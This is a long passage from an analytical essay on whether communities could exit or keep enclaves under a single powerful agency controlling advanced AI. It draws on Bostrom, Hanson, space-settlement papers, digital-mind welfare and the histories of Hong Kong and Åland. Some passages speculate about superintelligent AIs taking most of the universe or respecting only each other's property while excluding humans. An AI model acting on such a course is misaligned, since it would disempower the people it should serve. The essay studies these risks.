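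A separate court would help. Canada's government appoints the judges of its Supreme Court, and Quebec refused to take part in the 1998 case, yet the judges imposed a duty on both sides. Judges in Alberta ruled against what their own provincial government wanted. But those governments also faced pressure from voters, an independent press and other countries. A court inside the order would have less of that pressure to support a ruling that the agency had to give up territory.

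Choice theories have a practical advantage here because verifying a vote is much easier than proving an injustice. A few hundred families could count their ballots in public in one evening. But the agency could try to influence how they voted, and it would probably also judge whether they were able to run a state. It could claim that no community can defend itself without the agency's AI, which would be true if the agency had kept that technology to itself.

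## What could departing communities be forbidden to do?

A central agency might keep its most powerful technology to itself to preserve its own supremacy or to protect everyone else. Even a well-meaning agency would hesitate to let a departing community do whatever it liked. The community might build a weapon that could kill people on the other side of the world, or mistreat people or digital minds who had no way out. If it reached space, it might take resources that everyone else had expected to share.

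### The laboratory that nobody watches

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but among billions of people a few would do it out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual".

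Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Under present governance, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

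The danger from a single enclave depends on the weapon it could build. Suppose five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Some cities might be lost, but most would probably survive. If they could instead make a sufficiently deadly pathogen, one group could kill billions with a single release. Bostrom therefore writes that it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to control such a technology. He compares a state that refused to do so, perhaps out of respect for its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

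An agency that watched 999 communities out of 1,000 might hardly reduce the danger at all. Anyone who wanted to make the pathogen would have a strong reason to move to the one it didn't watch, and a guaranteed freedom to move would help them get there.

Bostrom's most extreme remedy is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck that records sound and video, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 a year per person, this would cost less than 1% of world output. The farming families in the valley refuse to let AI judge them, so the device would destroy the way of life that their enclave exists to protect. They have no laboratory, but terrorists could also claim to be farmers to avoid wearing the device.

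### A second superintelligence

A community might also want its own superintelligence, perhaps only to defend itself. Bostrom cites the race to build one as a real case where competition could push people into risking everyone's lives. A leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A departing community could restart that race. Even if it meant well, it might lose control of what it built. If the new system could improve itself very quickly, the agency might have only one chance to stop it.

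Controlling advanced AI probably requires less surveillance than controlling pathogens. Training the most capable AI has so far taken huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and a data centre is much harder to hide than a test tube. The agency could track chips and power use without monitoring people's homes. This would become less effective if training came to need far fewer chips and much less electricity, or if someone stole a finished model, which fits on ordinary storage drives.

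The agency would also have a selfish reason to ban rival superintelligences, because they might be the only things that could resist it. If the agency went bad, a rival would be extremely valuable. The ban still seems right while the agency is decent, since a reckless race to build them could kill people in every community. But people who give up their only means of defence have a strong claim to some other protection.

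### Victims who cannot leave

A right of exit does little for a small child or a prisoner, and it may do nothing for a digital mind (one that runs on computing hardware), because the computer's owner can decide whether the mind ever learns of the outside world or sends a message to it. Someone would have to find such a mind before addressing the separate problem of how it could leave.

*Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that unless something stops them, some people will horrifically abuse digital minds on their own computers. Such minds might suffer more intensely than any animal can, and their owners might be able to prolong the suffering. The post suggests that futurists have neglected this problem because they expected AI to bring either a singleton utopia or human extinction. An order with thousands of private enclaves would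 be neither. Because software is easy to copy, an enclave of 300 people might contain millions of victims.

*The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) argues for precautions even though nobody yet knows how to tell whether a computer program can suffer. Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release poison gas when one of them hears what might be knocking. It would be reckless to carry on just because the noise might be the wind. He describes British rules on animal experiments as a possible model. The project, the researchers and the laboratory all need licences, and researchers must replace animals with other methods where they can, use fewer of them, and reduce their pain.

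Encryption could defeat a system of this kind. With ordinary encryption, a computer usually has to decrypt data before working on it, so an inspector with access to the machine might be able to read its memory at that moment. Fully homomorphic encryption prevents this by letting the computer perform every step on data its owner has encrypted and produce an encrypted result. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* applies the idea to conscious minds. An inspector could measure the computer's electricity use and copy everything in its memory, and still not know whether it was forecasting the weather or tormenting somebody.

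This method is currently so slow that running a mind with it would be expensive, but cheaper computing could change that. The agency could demand the key, but the owner might refuse or say that he had lost it. It could ban large encrypted computations, but then communities would lose a good way to protect medical records and private plans from the agency. Cryptographers can also let an owner prove a fact about a program without revealing anything else, but that would help only if someone could state precisely what makes a program free of suffering.

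The case for inspecting large computers is strong because a mind mistreated on one cannot complain, leave or even show that it exists. This case doesn't apply to the valley, which has no computers that could run a mind.

### Leavers who take the stars

Otsuka's imaginary archipelago had more good islands than anyone needed, so people who left took nothing from those who stayed. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, explains why space might not offer the same abundance. In his model, settlers travel to a star or another "oasis" of resources, build up an economy there and send out ships to the next. Nobody can enforce property rights in an unoccupied oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.

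Suppose some settlers stop to build a pleasant civilisation while others spend everything on faster ships. The second group reaches the next stars first, and its descendants do the same. After many generations, the people at the frontier are those who gave up most for speed, even if the first settlers had gentler values. They also waste a great deal, because on average only one ship from each colony survives to found another. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks.

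In a standard model of contests, rivals spend part of a prize's value competing for it. Suppose a star system is worth 100 and each competitor's chance of winning it equals its share of the total spending. Two equal competitors will each spend 25, which together is half of the prize's value. Four will each spend 18.75, which together is three quarters. A single owner would not have to spend anything on competing.

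The central agency would not have to stop every departure. Hanson (2008) argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that a home economy that is still growing fast can overtake early leavers with richer and more advanced forces. Once its growth slows and enough different groups are moving away quickly, it can no longer threaten or reward them effectively. A settlement on Mars would therefore pose little risk, but the agency might be unable to recall a fast ship to another star.

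This argument is more speculative than the one about pathogens. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will describe at least 5% of humanity's descendants well, and he doesn't calculate what share of the available resources the race would burn. He describes many short journeys, whereas *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, considers long-range settlement. This would use limited resources and take few generations, so selection would have less time to change the settlers. But the paper adds that competition among those settlers could lead them to behave differently.

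Near the speed of light, even a small increase in speed also takes much more energy. On a journey of ten light years, a ship travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive about a month before one travelling at 99%, but it would need roughly three and a half times as much kinetic energy. Settlers might decide that arriving a month earlier was not worth the extra energy, unless the first to arrive would own the whole star.

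Since the race comes from the lack of property rights, the agency could give each community a share of space and let it leave. The agency would still need a way to keep settlers within their share, such as putting an AI that obeys the agency on every ship. The settlers would then live in a distant enclave, without full external exit.

### How a good reason grows

Critics can accept all these dangers and still fear that an agency would use them to justify broader control. A ban on pathogens could become a ban on biology, and later on teaching it. Bostrom defines technology so broadly that "ideologies, concepts, and memes" also count as possible black balls, so an agency that adopted his definition could treat a religion as a dangerous technology. An agency allowed to rescue suffering digital minds could also decide that strict parents are making their children suffer, and intervene. It could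 stretch a rule against taking common resources to cover almost anything, since every farm uses land and water that somebody else could have had.

Fear would make this easier. Bostrom expects that if homemade bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also argues that only hours or days might separate a dangerous discovery from its use, so the world might need to build its surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby. He admits that such a system would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a bad ruler could switch on.

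He does limit the argument to the power to suppress things that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to global institutions strong enough to prevent catastrophes. But requiring a very large majority does little to protect a few hundred families whose way of life most people dislike. Requiring a risk of catastrophe protects them much better, provided that someone other than the agency decides when that requirement is met.

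*Singleton*, a post on the risks and benefits of world government, gives a reason to be less pessimistic. Some countries usually stop partway down any slippery slope, so researchers should ask what stopped them. Britain installed a great many surveillance cameras and remained a democracy, so surveillance does not always end in tyranny. But Britain also had elections, courts and foreign rivals, and a singleton would lack at least the rivals.

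### One island under three rules

The agency could limit itself to banning the technologies on a public list. It could instead let inspectors look anywhere, but only for named harms. Or it could leave a community alone until someone proved that it was harming outsiders.

Imagine an island of 3,000 engineers and biologists who want to govern themselves. They make their own vaccines, run digital minds in an encrypted data centre, and are building a ship that can copy itself at every star it reaches. Without the council's knowledge, one biologist is making a virus deadlier, and one programmer is tormenting the minds he created.

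| Rule | Inspection the island would need | Privacy it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban named technologies** | Checks on the laboratory, its orders, the chips and the launch site | Homes, conversations and most work |
| **Inspect for named harms** | Access to any building or computer, including encryption keys | Only what inspectors cannot record or pass on |
| **Require proof of harm to outsiders** | None until someone brings evidence to a court | Almost everything |

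A list of banned technologies would probably stop the ship before launch. It might also stop the biologist, if she needed DNA from outside. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not own the machines. The list would not stop the programmer unless it also covered unlicensed digital minds and the licence gave inspectors a way past the encryption. Nor would it stop the biologist if she found a new method that needed only kitchen equipment. Adding that method to the list could make things worse, because other people would learn from a public ban what to try.

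Inspectors might still find her if they could look anywhere for mass-casualty weapons, but they would have to watch kitchens as well as laboratories. To protect privacy, Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must approve the surveillance system's operation and officials see only the information they need. On the island, an AI could watch everyone and report only signs of a weapon. The islanders would have to trust that it reported nothing else, and under a single central agency the approving parties might not really be independent. Inspectors with the keys could also examine the programmer's computer, but they would still lack a reliable test for suffering.

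Requiring proof of harm would work well if the island polluted its neighbours' fishing grounds, because a court could order it to stop and pay compensation. Bostrom similarly thinks that governments can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who get away with it. But the first proof against the biologist might be an epidemic. The ship would be out of reach by the time anyone could show that it had taken too much. The programmer could not be punished even if he confessed, because his victims are not outsiders.

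The agency should match the rule to the harm, because no single rule suits all these cases. It could require proof for ordinary harms and use a short list for technologies that could do vast or irreversible damage. Inspectors could search for named harms, but only inside licensed places such as pathogen laboratories and large data centres. The islanders would have inspectors in two buildings and at the launch site, but not in their homes, and the valley would have almost none. This arrangement would miss a pathogen made in a kitchen. If making one at home became easy, the case for watching everyone would be very hard to rebut, and even people in the valley might lose their privacy.

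The agency should not control the list alone. It could, for example, add the valley's clinic, arguing that human doctors might miss the first cases of an epidemic. That is a real risk, but inspectors could reduce it by testing the valley's wastewater for disease, without putting an AI in the consulting room. The communities could insist that each addition require their approval and expire after a few years unless they renewed it.

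## Where could people go, and what would they live on?

Even if the central agency let departing communities do almost anything, they would still need land, energy, supplies and some way to keep what they had. The valley's farming families grow their own food and could heat their homes with wood, but the antibiotics in their clinic and the spare parts for their water pumps come from factories outside. Even after recognising the valley's independence, the agency could close the road and wait for these supplies to run out, much as Moscow blockaded Lithuania in 1990.

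The island of engineers would find independence harder. Its data centre needs a lot of electricity and a regular supply of new chips, and no country today makes the most advanced chips alone. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, essential parts of the supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Three thousand islanders could not replace that supply chain. Advanced AI might eventually design a compact factory that makes almost anything, but the islanders would need the design and the raw materials, and the agency might control both. Until then they would have to trade, which they could do only if others respected their property.

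### Who would enforce a title deed?

In a world of many states, a person whose government takes her land may have savings abroad, and foreign courts or investors may punish the theft. Under a singleton, the agency is the only final enforcer, so people would keep their land, machines and savings only as long as it let them.

*Dos Capital* quotes several critics who doubt that property would survive advanced AI in any form. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka adds that ownership has not survived past changes of this size. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, mocks people who accept that their labour will lose its value but expect their AI shares to buy galaxies.

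Property might survive if AI systems do what existing institutions tell them. Scott Alexander points out in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten) that AI companies and governments each have a reason to make AI obey them. Neither has much reason to let it redistribute everything according to its own moral judgment. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments would stay in charge and that voters would tax the largest fortunes, which would change who owned what without abolishing ownership.

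A small group that controlled a superintelligence might also invent a new kind of property. If its members disagreed about what to do with the universe, they could divide space into sectors instead of fighting. They would build the next generation of AIs to obey each owner inside that owner's sector, respect the borders, and enforce a few common rules, such as a ban on tormenting digital minds. Ownership would be more secure than under a deed, because the AIs guarding each sector would have no motivation to cross the borders.

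If many independent AIs existed, they might keep the peace with the same property laws that protect people, as Hanson hoped. An AI that robbed weak owners might make strong ones worry about their own property. But AIs could agree to respect only one another's property and exclude humans, much as road builders ignore the territories that wolf packs generally respect among themselves.

The two sides differ mainly about whom the AI would obey. Yudkowsky expects that people will fail to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. Those who think property could last assume that people succeed, and that whoever is in charge either values property or would rather respect it than fight over it. They also tend to expect a slower transition, in which courts and parliaments have time to adapt the old rules.

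Even if they are right, the farming families in the valley gain little. Members of a ruling group would respect one another's sectors because each had some power when they made the deal, but the families would have had none. Their land would be safe if the agency had bound itself to protect it, or if they could defend it themselves, but a few hundred families could not hold off an agency with the best AI in the world.

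### An equal share or a fixed territory?

An agency that wanted to provide for leavers could give every person an equal share of everything. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Each of 8 billion people would get 250 billion of them, roughly a galaxy's worth.

Who should get a share is much less clear. Forethought asks whether future generations and digital people should, and what to do about people who have no use for a distant star. If nobody settles these questions, it expects the rule to be "seizers keepers", under which whoever arrives first keeps what they find. This rule could determine who holds power long before anyone reaches another star, because the Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that captured a good part of the Sun's output could outgrow all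 the others without attacking them.

Goldstein and Salib worry more about equal or common ownership than about first arrivals claiming resources. If a thousand people each own a small piece of an asteroid, any of them can block its use and hold out for a bigger payment. If everyone owns it together, nobody has much reason to develop it. They prefer clear, medium-sized holdings, even if these go to whoever arrives first, because they expect trade to move resources to whoever can use them best. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel no longer dominate their world markets, despite huge early leads.

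This is a good argument about economic growth but a much weaker one about exit. Trade moves a valley to whoever will pay the most for it, and families who want a quiet life can rarely outbid a mining company. Goldstein and Salib also rely on democratic governments to break up firms that grow too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. If the agency held all the best sites, there would be no higher authority to break it up.

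Population growth creates trouble for any fixed endowment. Suppose the valley has 2,000 people and 4,000 hectares, or 2 hectares each. Every time the population doubles, each member's share halves:

*share after n doublings = original share ÷ 2ⁿ*

Ten doublings of the valley's population would cut each person's share of the land to 1/1,024 of what it was. The valley would then hold about 2 million people, with 20 square metres each. The Amish population of North America has been doubling about every 20 years, and at that rate ten doublings would take only two centuries.

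The agency could avoid this by giving everyone a share at birth, but then population growth would shrink everyone else's share. If one of two communities of 1,000 people doubled ten times while the other stayed the same size, dividing everything equally among the living would give the growing community 99.9% of the total. If each community had a fixed half instead, the small one would keep its land, and the growing one would have to support its larger population from its own half. Astral Codex Ten describes the same problem with a basic income. With artificial wombs and robot nannies, one person could have a million children and leave everyone else to support them, so someone would have to limit the number.

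A fixed territory therefore suits the valley better, but it does nothing for people like Ruth, the doctor who left without a share of the land. A mixed scheme would work better than either scheme alone. Each community would have a territory that did not grow with its numbers, each person would have a modest income that followed them when they moved, and the agency would keep some empty land for people who wanted to found new communities. Officials would have to judge which new communities were genuine, since any group could split in two on paper to claim a second territory. The empty land would also eventually run out if the total population kept growing.

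### Earth for some, the galaxies for others

*Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing resources according to what people want them for. Most human wishes, such as raising children or praying at a holy site, require only a modest amount of matter, but it must be close to home. Some moral aims, such as creating as much happiness as possible, can always be advanced with more resources, and a distant galaxy is as useful for them as a near one. Earth and its surroundings would therefore go to ordinary ways of life, and the rest would go to these larger aims. If ordinary life got 1% of resources and the larger aims got 99%, people on each side might get about 99% of what they wanted.

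The result would look like a set of shells around the Earth. Life in the innermost shell would be much like life today, without its worst cruelties. Farther out, people would live for centuries, redesign their bodies or move into simulated worlds. The outermost shells might contain nothing that people today would recognise as a person.

The essay gives such an outcome only about a 5% chance. Resources would have to go to whoever valued them most. Holders of both kinds of value would need comparable influence when the resources were divided, they would still have to want different things, and the division would have to last. A comment on *Stratified Utopia* adds that many rival values call for scale, so their holders would still have to divide the distant regions among themselves.

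For people on Earth, the last condition would be the most worrying. Their neighbours would have 99 times their resources. If attack came to take fewer resources than defence, or if those neighbours began to want the Earth too, ordinary people could do very little about it. The proposal also includes firewalls that keep information from the outer shells out of the inner ones, so someone on Earth might be free to move outwards but have no way to find out what was there.

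Humanity might also have to bargain for its share. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes "cosmic bargains", in which people accept a limited part of the universe and superintelligent AIs take the rest. Even 1% of the reachable stars would be 2.5 billion for each person now alive, so a small share could be ample. Getting the AIs to honour the bargain is the hard part. Humans have some leverage while they can still refuse to release such systems, and an AI might keep its word to earn the trust of other powers. But the survey notes that people who could read an AI's mind well enough to believe its promise could probably have built one that shared their aims. Without leverage, people would have to take what the AIs offered. All of humanity would then live in an enclave, and because the bargain settles the matter once, people born later could not ask for different terms.

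### How much room is there in space?

Settling other stars would relieve crowding for a while. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so a population growing at a steady rate *g* has to expand its frontier at a speed of *g* × distance ÷ 3. At 1% a year, the frontier would have to move at the speed of light once it was 300 light years away, and after that the population would grow faster than settlers could reach new stars. A population that stopped growing before then would never reach this limit. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) used growth rates of roughly 0.9% to 1.2% and found that the limit would arrive between 2900 and 3400. Using lower forecasts for growth after 2100, it put the limit about 10,000 years away.

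Distance also makes people harder to govern. A message takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, a delay that would hardly trouble a central agency. But if a settlement 100 light years away stopped obeying, the agency would not know for a century. A fleet travelling at 99% of the speed of light would need another 101 years to get there, so the settlers would have about two centuries to prepare.

They would lose this protection if the agency's machines had arrived before them. An AI probe that carried the agency's goals could govern a star system without instructions from home. According to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), settlement would take at most about 300 million years to spread across the galaxy, because the motion of the stars would carry settlers around, and only about 100,000 years if its probes travelled close to the speed of light.

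Even a short head start would matter. Suppose the agency sends out self-copying probes at 90% of the speed of light, and a group of leavers follows 20 years later at 99%. The leavers catch up after 200 years of travel, 198 light years from home. The probes will have reached every nearer star in that direction first. If both travel at the same speed, the leavers never catch up.

Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, found a similar effect among alien civilisations that expand towards each other. Faster ships help a civilisation that starts late, but only up to a point, because its earlier neighbour has been expanding faster too. A latecomer with two such neighbours can be blocked in every direction. People leaving the Earth would be worse off than Olson's latecomers because they would start at the centre of the agency's territory.

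The expansion of the universe offers a more complete escape. Distant galaxies are receding so fast that no signal or ship leaving Earth today could ever reach one whose redshift, a measure of how far expansion has stretched its light, is now above 1.69. Many of these galaxies are still visible from Earth. Expansion can also cut settlers off from home. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that if a civilisation spreads at more than about 26% of the speed of light, most of the volume it finally occupies will never be able to signal its home galaxy. An agency on Earth could never learn what a colony there was doing or respond to it. Unlike an independent colony on Mars, such a colony would not threaten the agency's supremacy at home.

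The expansion of the universe closes off this route very slowly. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach. If nobody launched anything for 1,000 years, the loss would be one part in five million. The agency could therefore hold back its probes with little loss while people decided how to divide space, and it could leave a region empty for people who might want to leave later. Forethought suggests that new space laws could make travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement, and that such laws should expire unless governments renew them. Under a single agency, the communities would have to give that agreement.

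Most people would still need someone else's ship to leave Earth. Alexander thinks the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires could not fill a galaxy by themselves, so the owners of colony worlds might compete for settlers by offering good conditions. The owners might instead fill their worlds with their own descendants, or with people they had designed, and leave everyone else on Earth. Ordinary people would then again face a ruler who loses nothing if they stay away.

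A very long voyage would also commit people who never chose to leave. If a family from the valley boards a ship for a 500-year journey, the parents choose to go, but some 20 generations will live and die on board. Those who arrive may find that faster travellers settled the planet centuries earlier. No human body could make a journey of billions of light years, so the travellers best able to escape the agency for good would probably be digital minds.

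### When the person leaving is a program

A digital mind could travel as a signal, needs no air or food, and could sleep through a million years, but leaving in the first place may be harder for it than for any human. Iris, one of the minds in the island's data centre, wants to get away from the programmer who created and torments her. Unlike Ruth, who could walk to the embassy, Iris cannot even think unless somebody's hardware runs her.

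The programmer can pause her as soon as she asks to leave. If he restarts her a century later, she will feel as though no time has passed. A human council can wear people down, but it can't make them forget a decision they had already made. The programmer can do this by loading a backup from the day before she made hers. He can then try a different argument on her, and repeat this until some version of her says she would rather stay.

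Suppose a data centre in the city agrees to take Iris. Software usually moves by copying, so one Iris wakes up in the city while another is still on the island, with the same memories and the same wish to leave. A comment on *Stratified Utopia* imagines a pleasant version of this, in which everyone stays on Earth and has millions of copies in space. For Iris it would be horrible, because the Iris on the island would still be there. Deleting the Iris on the island would make the transfer look like a move, but if she is awake, that may be killing her. It would be safer to pause her first, copy her, check the copy, and never run the old file again. Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive even that, so Iris should decide whether to risk it.

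For her departure to count, someone would have to guarantee at least the following:

- **A protected request.** She can reach an outside body directly, and from that moment the programmer may not pause, slow down, edit or restore her.
- **Somewhere to run.** She has hardware and electricity that her new host cannot switch off at will, and an income to pay for them.
- **A complete transfer.** All her memories go with her, along with any encryption keys they need, and someone she trusts checks the result before anyone erases anything.
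- **Nobody left behind.** Every copy of her that is running has the same right to leave, and the programmer gives up the stored ones.

Property law could provide part of this. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes that AIs, like companies, should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. The proposal mainly aims to give humans and AIs a better option than trying to destroy each other, but the same rights would let Iris earn money, buy her own servers and take a host to court. She would first have to want these rights, though, and Forethought expects companies to train AIs not to ask for rights so that the companies can keep owning them. An AI trained this way might never make a request.

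If every digital mind were entitled to a share of land or energy, copying would be a way to claim more. The Amish population takes two centuries to double ten times, but a program's copies might do so in an afternoon. Goldstein and Salib say that the law would have to decide which AIs count as separate holders of rights, and that it might limit how fast they reproduce. A sensible rule would make whoever creates a copy provide for it out of their own share. Iris could then not gain land by copying herself, and the programmer would have to support each new victim.

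The guarantee about copies would be the hardest to enforce. The programmer can hand over every file that inspectors know about and still keep a copy of Iris on a hidden drive, and no test can prove that he hasn't. Inspectors could watch the large computers on which he might run her, but they would have to keep watching for as long as the drive might exist. Iris would therefore need the enforcer's help indefinitely, since someone could run a copy of her on the island at any time, whereas Ruth needed it only until she was safely settled in the city.

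## Have enclaves survived when a stronger power could abolish them?

Iris's safety would depend on an enforcer that could stop protecting her at any time. Some human communities have been in a similar position for decades or centuries, governing themselves or keeping an exemption from a general law under a state strong enough to end the arrangement. Their histories are the closest evidence we have about how the valley's farming families or the island's engineers might fare under a central agency, although each of these states had other states around it.

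### Hong Kong's fifty years

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration, a 1984 treaty, China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy in everything except foreign affairs and defence once Britain handed the city over in 1997. Hong Kong would keep its own laws, courts and finances. Hong Kong's Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau still includes "these policies will remain unchanged for 50 years" in its list of the terms. But the treaty named no court to settle disputes about it. China wrote the promise into the Basic Law, the city's constitution. The national legislature in Beijing can amend that law and its standing committee can interpret it, which gave China the final say on what its own promise meant.

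The arrangement worked fairly well for about two decades. In 2003 the Hong Kong government dropped a national security bill after about half a million people marched against it. In 2019 a plan to allow extradition to mainland China set off even larger protests, some of them violent. On 30 June 2020 the standing committee imposed a security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with up to life in prison, and it lets the city's chief executive choose which judges may hear such cases. The next year Beijing cut the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and had officials vet every candidate.

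The *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026), by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, describes what followed. No pro-democracy candidate stood in the election of December 2025, and turnout was 31.9%. A week later the Democratic Party, the city's largest pro-democracy party, voted to disband. After a fire killed at least 168 people, a student handed out flyers calling for an independent inquiry, and police arrested the student for alleged sedition. Jimmy Lai, the founder of a newspaper that had campaigned for democracy, received a 20-year sentence.

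The restrictions were still growing in 2026. In June the government gave the chief executive the power to certify any criminal case as a national security matter. According to Hong Kong Watch (2026), a campaign group, no court can question the certificate. In August a court convicted Lee Cheuk-yan and Chow Hang-tung, whose organisation used to hold a yearly vigil for the people killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In the FCDO's *Response to the Hong Kong Alliance leaders National Security Law verdict* (2026), a British minister said the authorities now treated "even peaceful acts of remembrance" as threats.

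China kept the Hong Kong courts that investors rely on but removed the freedoms that its opponents had used. The FCDO found that civil and commercial courts, and criminal courts outside security cases, still worked as before, with no evidence of government interference. In 2025 the legislature rejected a government bill to create a register of same-sex partnerships by 71 votes to 14. According to China Daily (2026), the Hong Kong government says the security law gives the city a stable business environment.

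After 2019 Beijing regarded Hong Kong's autonomy as a danger to its own rule. It also had less to lose by angering investors, because Hong Kong's economy had fallen from about 18% of the size of mainland China's in 1997 to under 3%. Britain declared China to be in continuing breach of the treaty and suspended extradition, but had no means of enforcing the treaty. In *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK's Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong*, the Chinese Embassy in the UK told Britain to stop interfering in "China's internal affairs".

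Britain, the outside guarantor, failed to protect Hong Kong as an enclave but gave many of its people a way to leave. It opened a visa route in 2021, and more than 150,000 people from Hong Kong have moved to Britain on it.

### Åland's mutual veto

Åland is a group of islands between Finland and Sweden with about 30,000 people, most of whom speak Swedish. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders wanted to join Sweden and refused Finland's offer of autonomy. The two countries came close to open conflict, so the dispute went to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. In 1921 the League gave Finland sovereignty over Åland but obliged it to guarantee the islanders' language, customs and self-government, according to *The special status of the Åland Islands*, by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs.

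The League's Council was supposed to oversee these guarantees. Åland's parliament could complain to it, but only through the Finnish government, which would forward the complaint with its own comments. *International guarantees for territorial autonomies* (Spiliopoulou Åkermark, 2025) reports that the islanders never used this right, although in 1924 alone Finland's president rejected 30 of the 62 bills that Åland's parliament sent him. They were busy building a government, and a local newspaper called an appeal to the League a last resort. The right may still have helped. Alarik Häggblom, who headed Åland's government in the 1970s, wrote that the guarantees had calmed relations with the mainland simply by existing.

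The League of Nations, which guaranteed Åland's autonomy, dissolved in 1946, and the Soviet Union objected to any new international guarantee. According to a 1950 United Nations study, Finland's obligation to the League was suspended until the UN decided to revive it, which the UN has never done. Spiliopoulou Åkermark calls the guarantees "frozen". Åland has therefore kept its autonomy for 80 years without an international guarantor.

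Finnish law has done much to protect Åland's autonomy. The Parliament of Finland's *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (1991) requires both parliaments to agree before the islands' autonomy can be amended or repealed. Finland must follow its procedure for changing the constitution, and Åland's parliament must approve by two thirds of the votes cast. Finland's president can annul an Åland law only after hearing from the Supreme Court, and only if the law exceeds Åland's powers or affects the country's security. In 1921 the Finnish envoy argued that supervision by the League of Nations was unnecessary because Finland already could not change the autonomy law without the islanders' consent. He turned out to have a point, although he represented the government that most wanted to avoid supervision.

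Finland is now asking for an exception that would let it expropriate property on Åland for national security, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Finland wants to be able to redeem properties in Åland* (2026). Åland's government would have to consent to each expropriation, and Åland's parliament must approve the change in the law before it takes effect.

Because the veto is mutual, it protects what an enclave already has but cannot make the stronger party agree to more. Åland had spent years negotiating a new autonomy act when Finland broke off the talks in October 2026 (Smeds 2026, *Johan Ehn*). The islanders missed out on a stronger position for the Swedish language, which the Åland politician Harry Jansson blamed on the nationalist Finns Party (Smeds 2026, *Det här gick Åland miste om*). The head of Åland's government called the outcome a "hard blow" (Smeds 2026, *Lantrådet*).

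Åland was also lucky in its neighbours. Sweden accepted Finland's ownership of the islands, and Finland remained a democracy that obeyed its own laws. Danzig, a mainly German city that Poland claimed, and Memel, a mainly German region in Lithuania, were less lucky. The League guaranteed Danzig's self-government, and leading members of its Council guaranteed Memel's. But Danzig's disputes with Poland came before almost every session of the Council until late 1927. Lithuania set up its own court to interpret Memel's statute, and the political scientist Thorsten Kalijarvi objected that this made Lithuania "both judge and party". Nazi Germany took both territories in 1939.

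In the same period, a local commission in Upper Silesia, a region divided between Germany and Poland, handled complaints more successfully. Under its Swiss president, Felix Calonder, it received 2,283 petitions from members of minorities and settled 1,929 of them amicably. The League's central procedure received 950 petitions, of which only 16 reached the Council's agenda. Calonder's opinions were not binding, and the treaty that set up his commission expired after 15 years. Still, a common enforcer that wanted to hear its enclaves' complaints would probably do better with many local offices like his than with one distant court.

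### Treaties that Congress could break

The United States made treaties with Native American nations until 1871. At first these nations could play rival empires against one another, but after the War of 1812 Britain stopped supporting them against American settlers. In the 1830s the United States forced many of the south-eastern nations to move west, promising them land there.

A treaty of 1867 promised the Kiowa and Comanche that nobody could take any of their shared reservation unless three quarters of the adult men signed an agreement. In 1892 federal officials collected signatures for a sale. The Kiowa said the officials had used fraud to get them and had too few, but Congress approved a version of the sale in 1900. A Kiowa leader named Lone Wolf sued to stop it.

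Lone Wolf lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). The court held that Congress had "plenary", or complete, authority over the tribes, that this power was political and outside the control of judges, and that Congress could pass laws that conflicted with a treaty. It described Congress's duty to act in good faith as "a moral obligation". The Kiowa had a written promise with a clear condition and a court independent of Congress, but neither helped them because the court decided that enforcing the promise was not its role.

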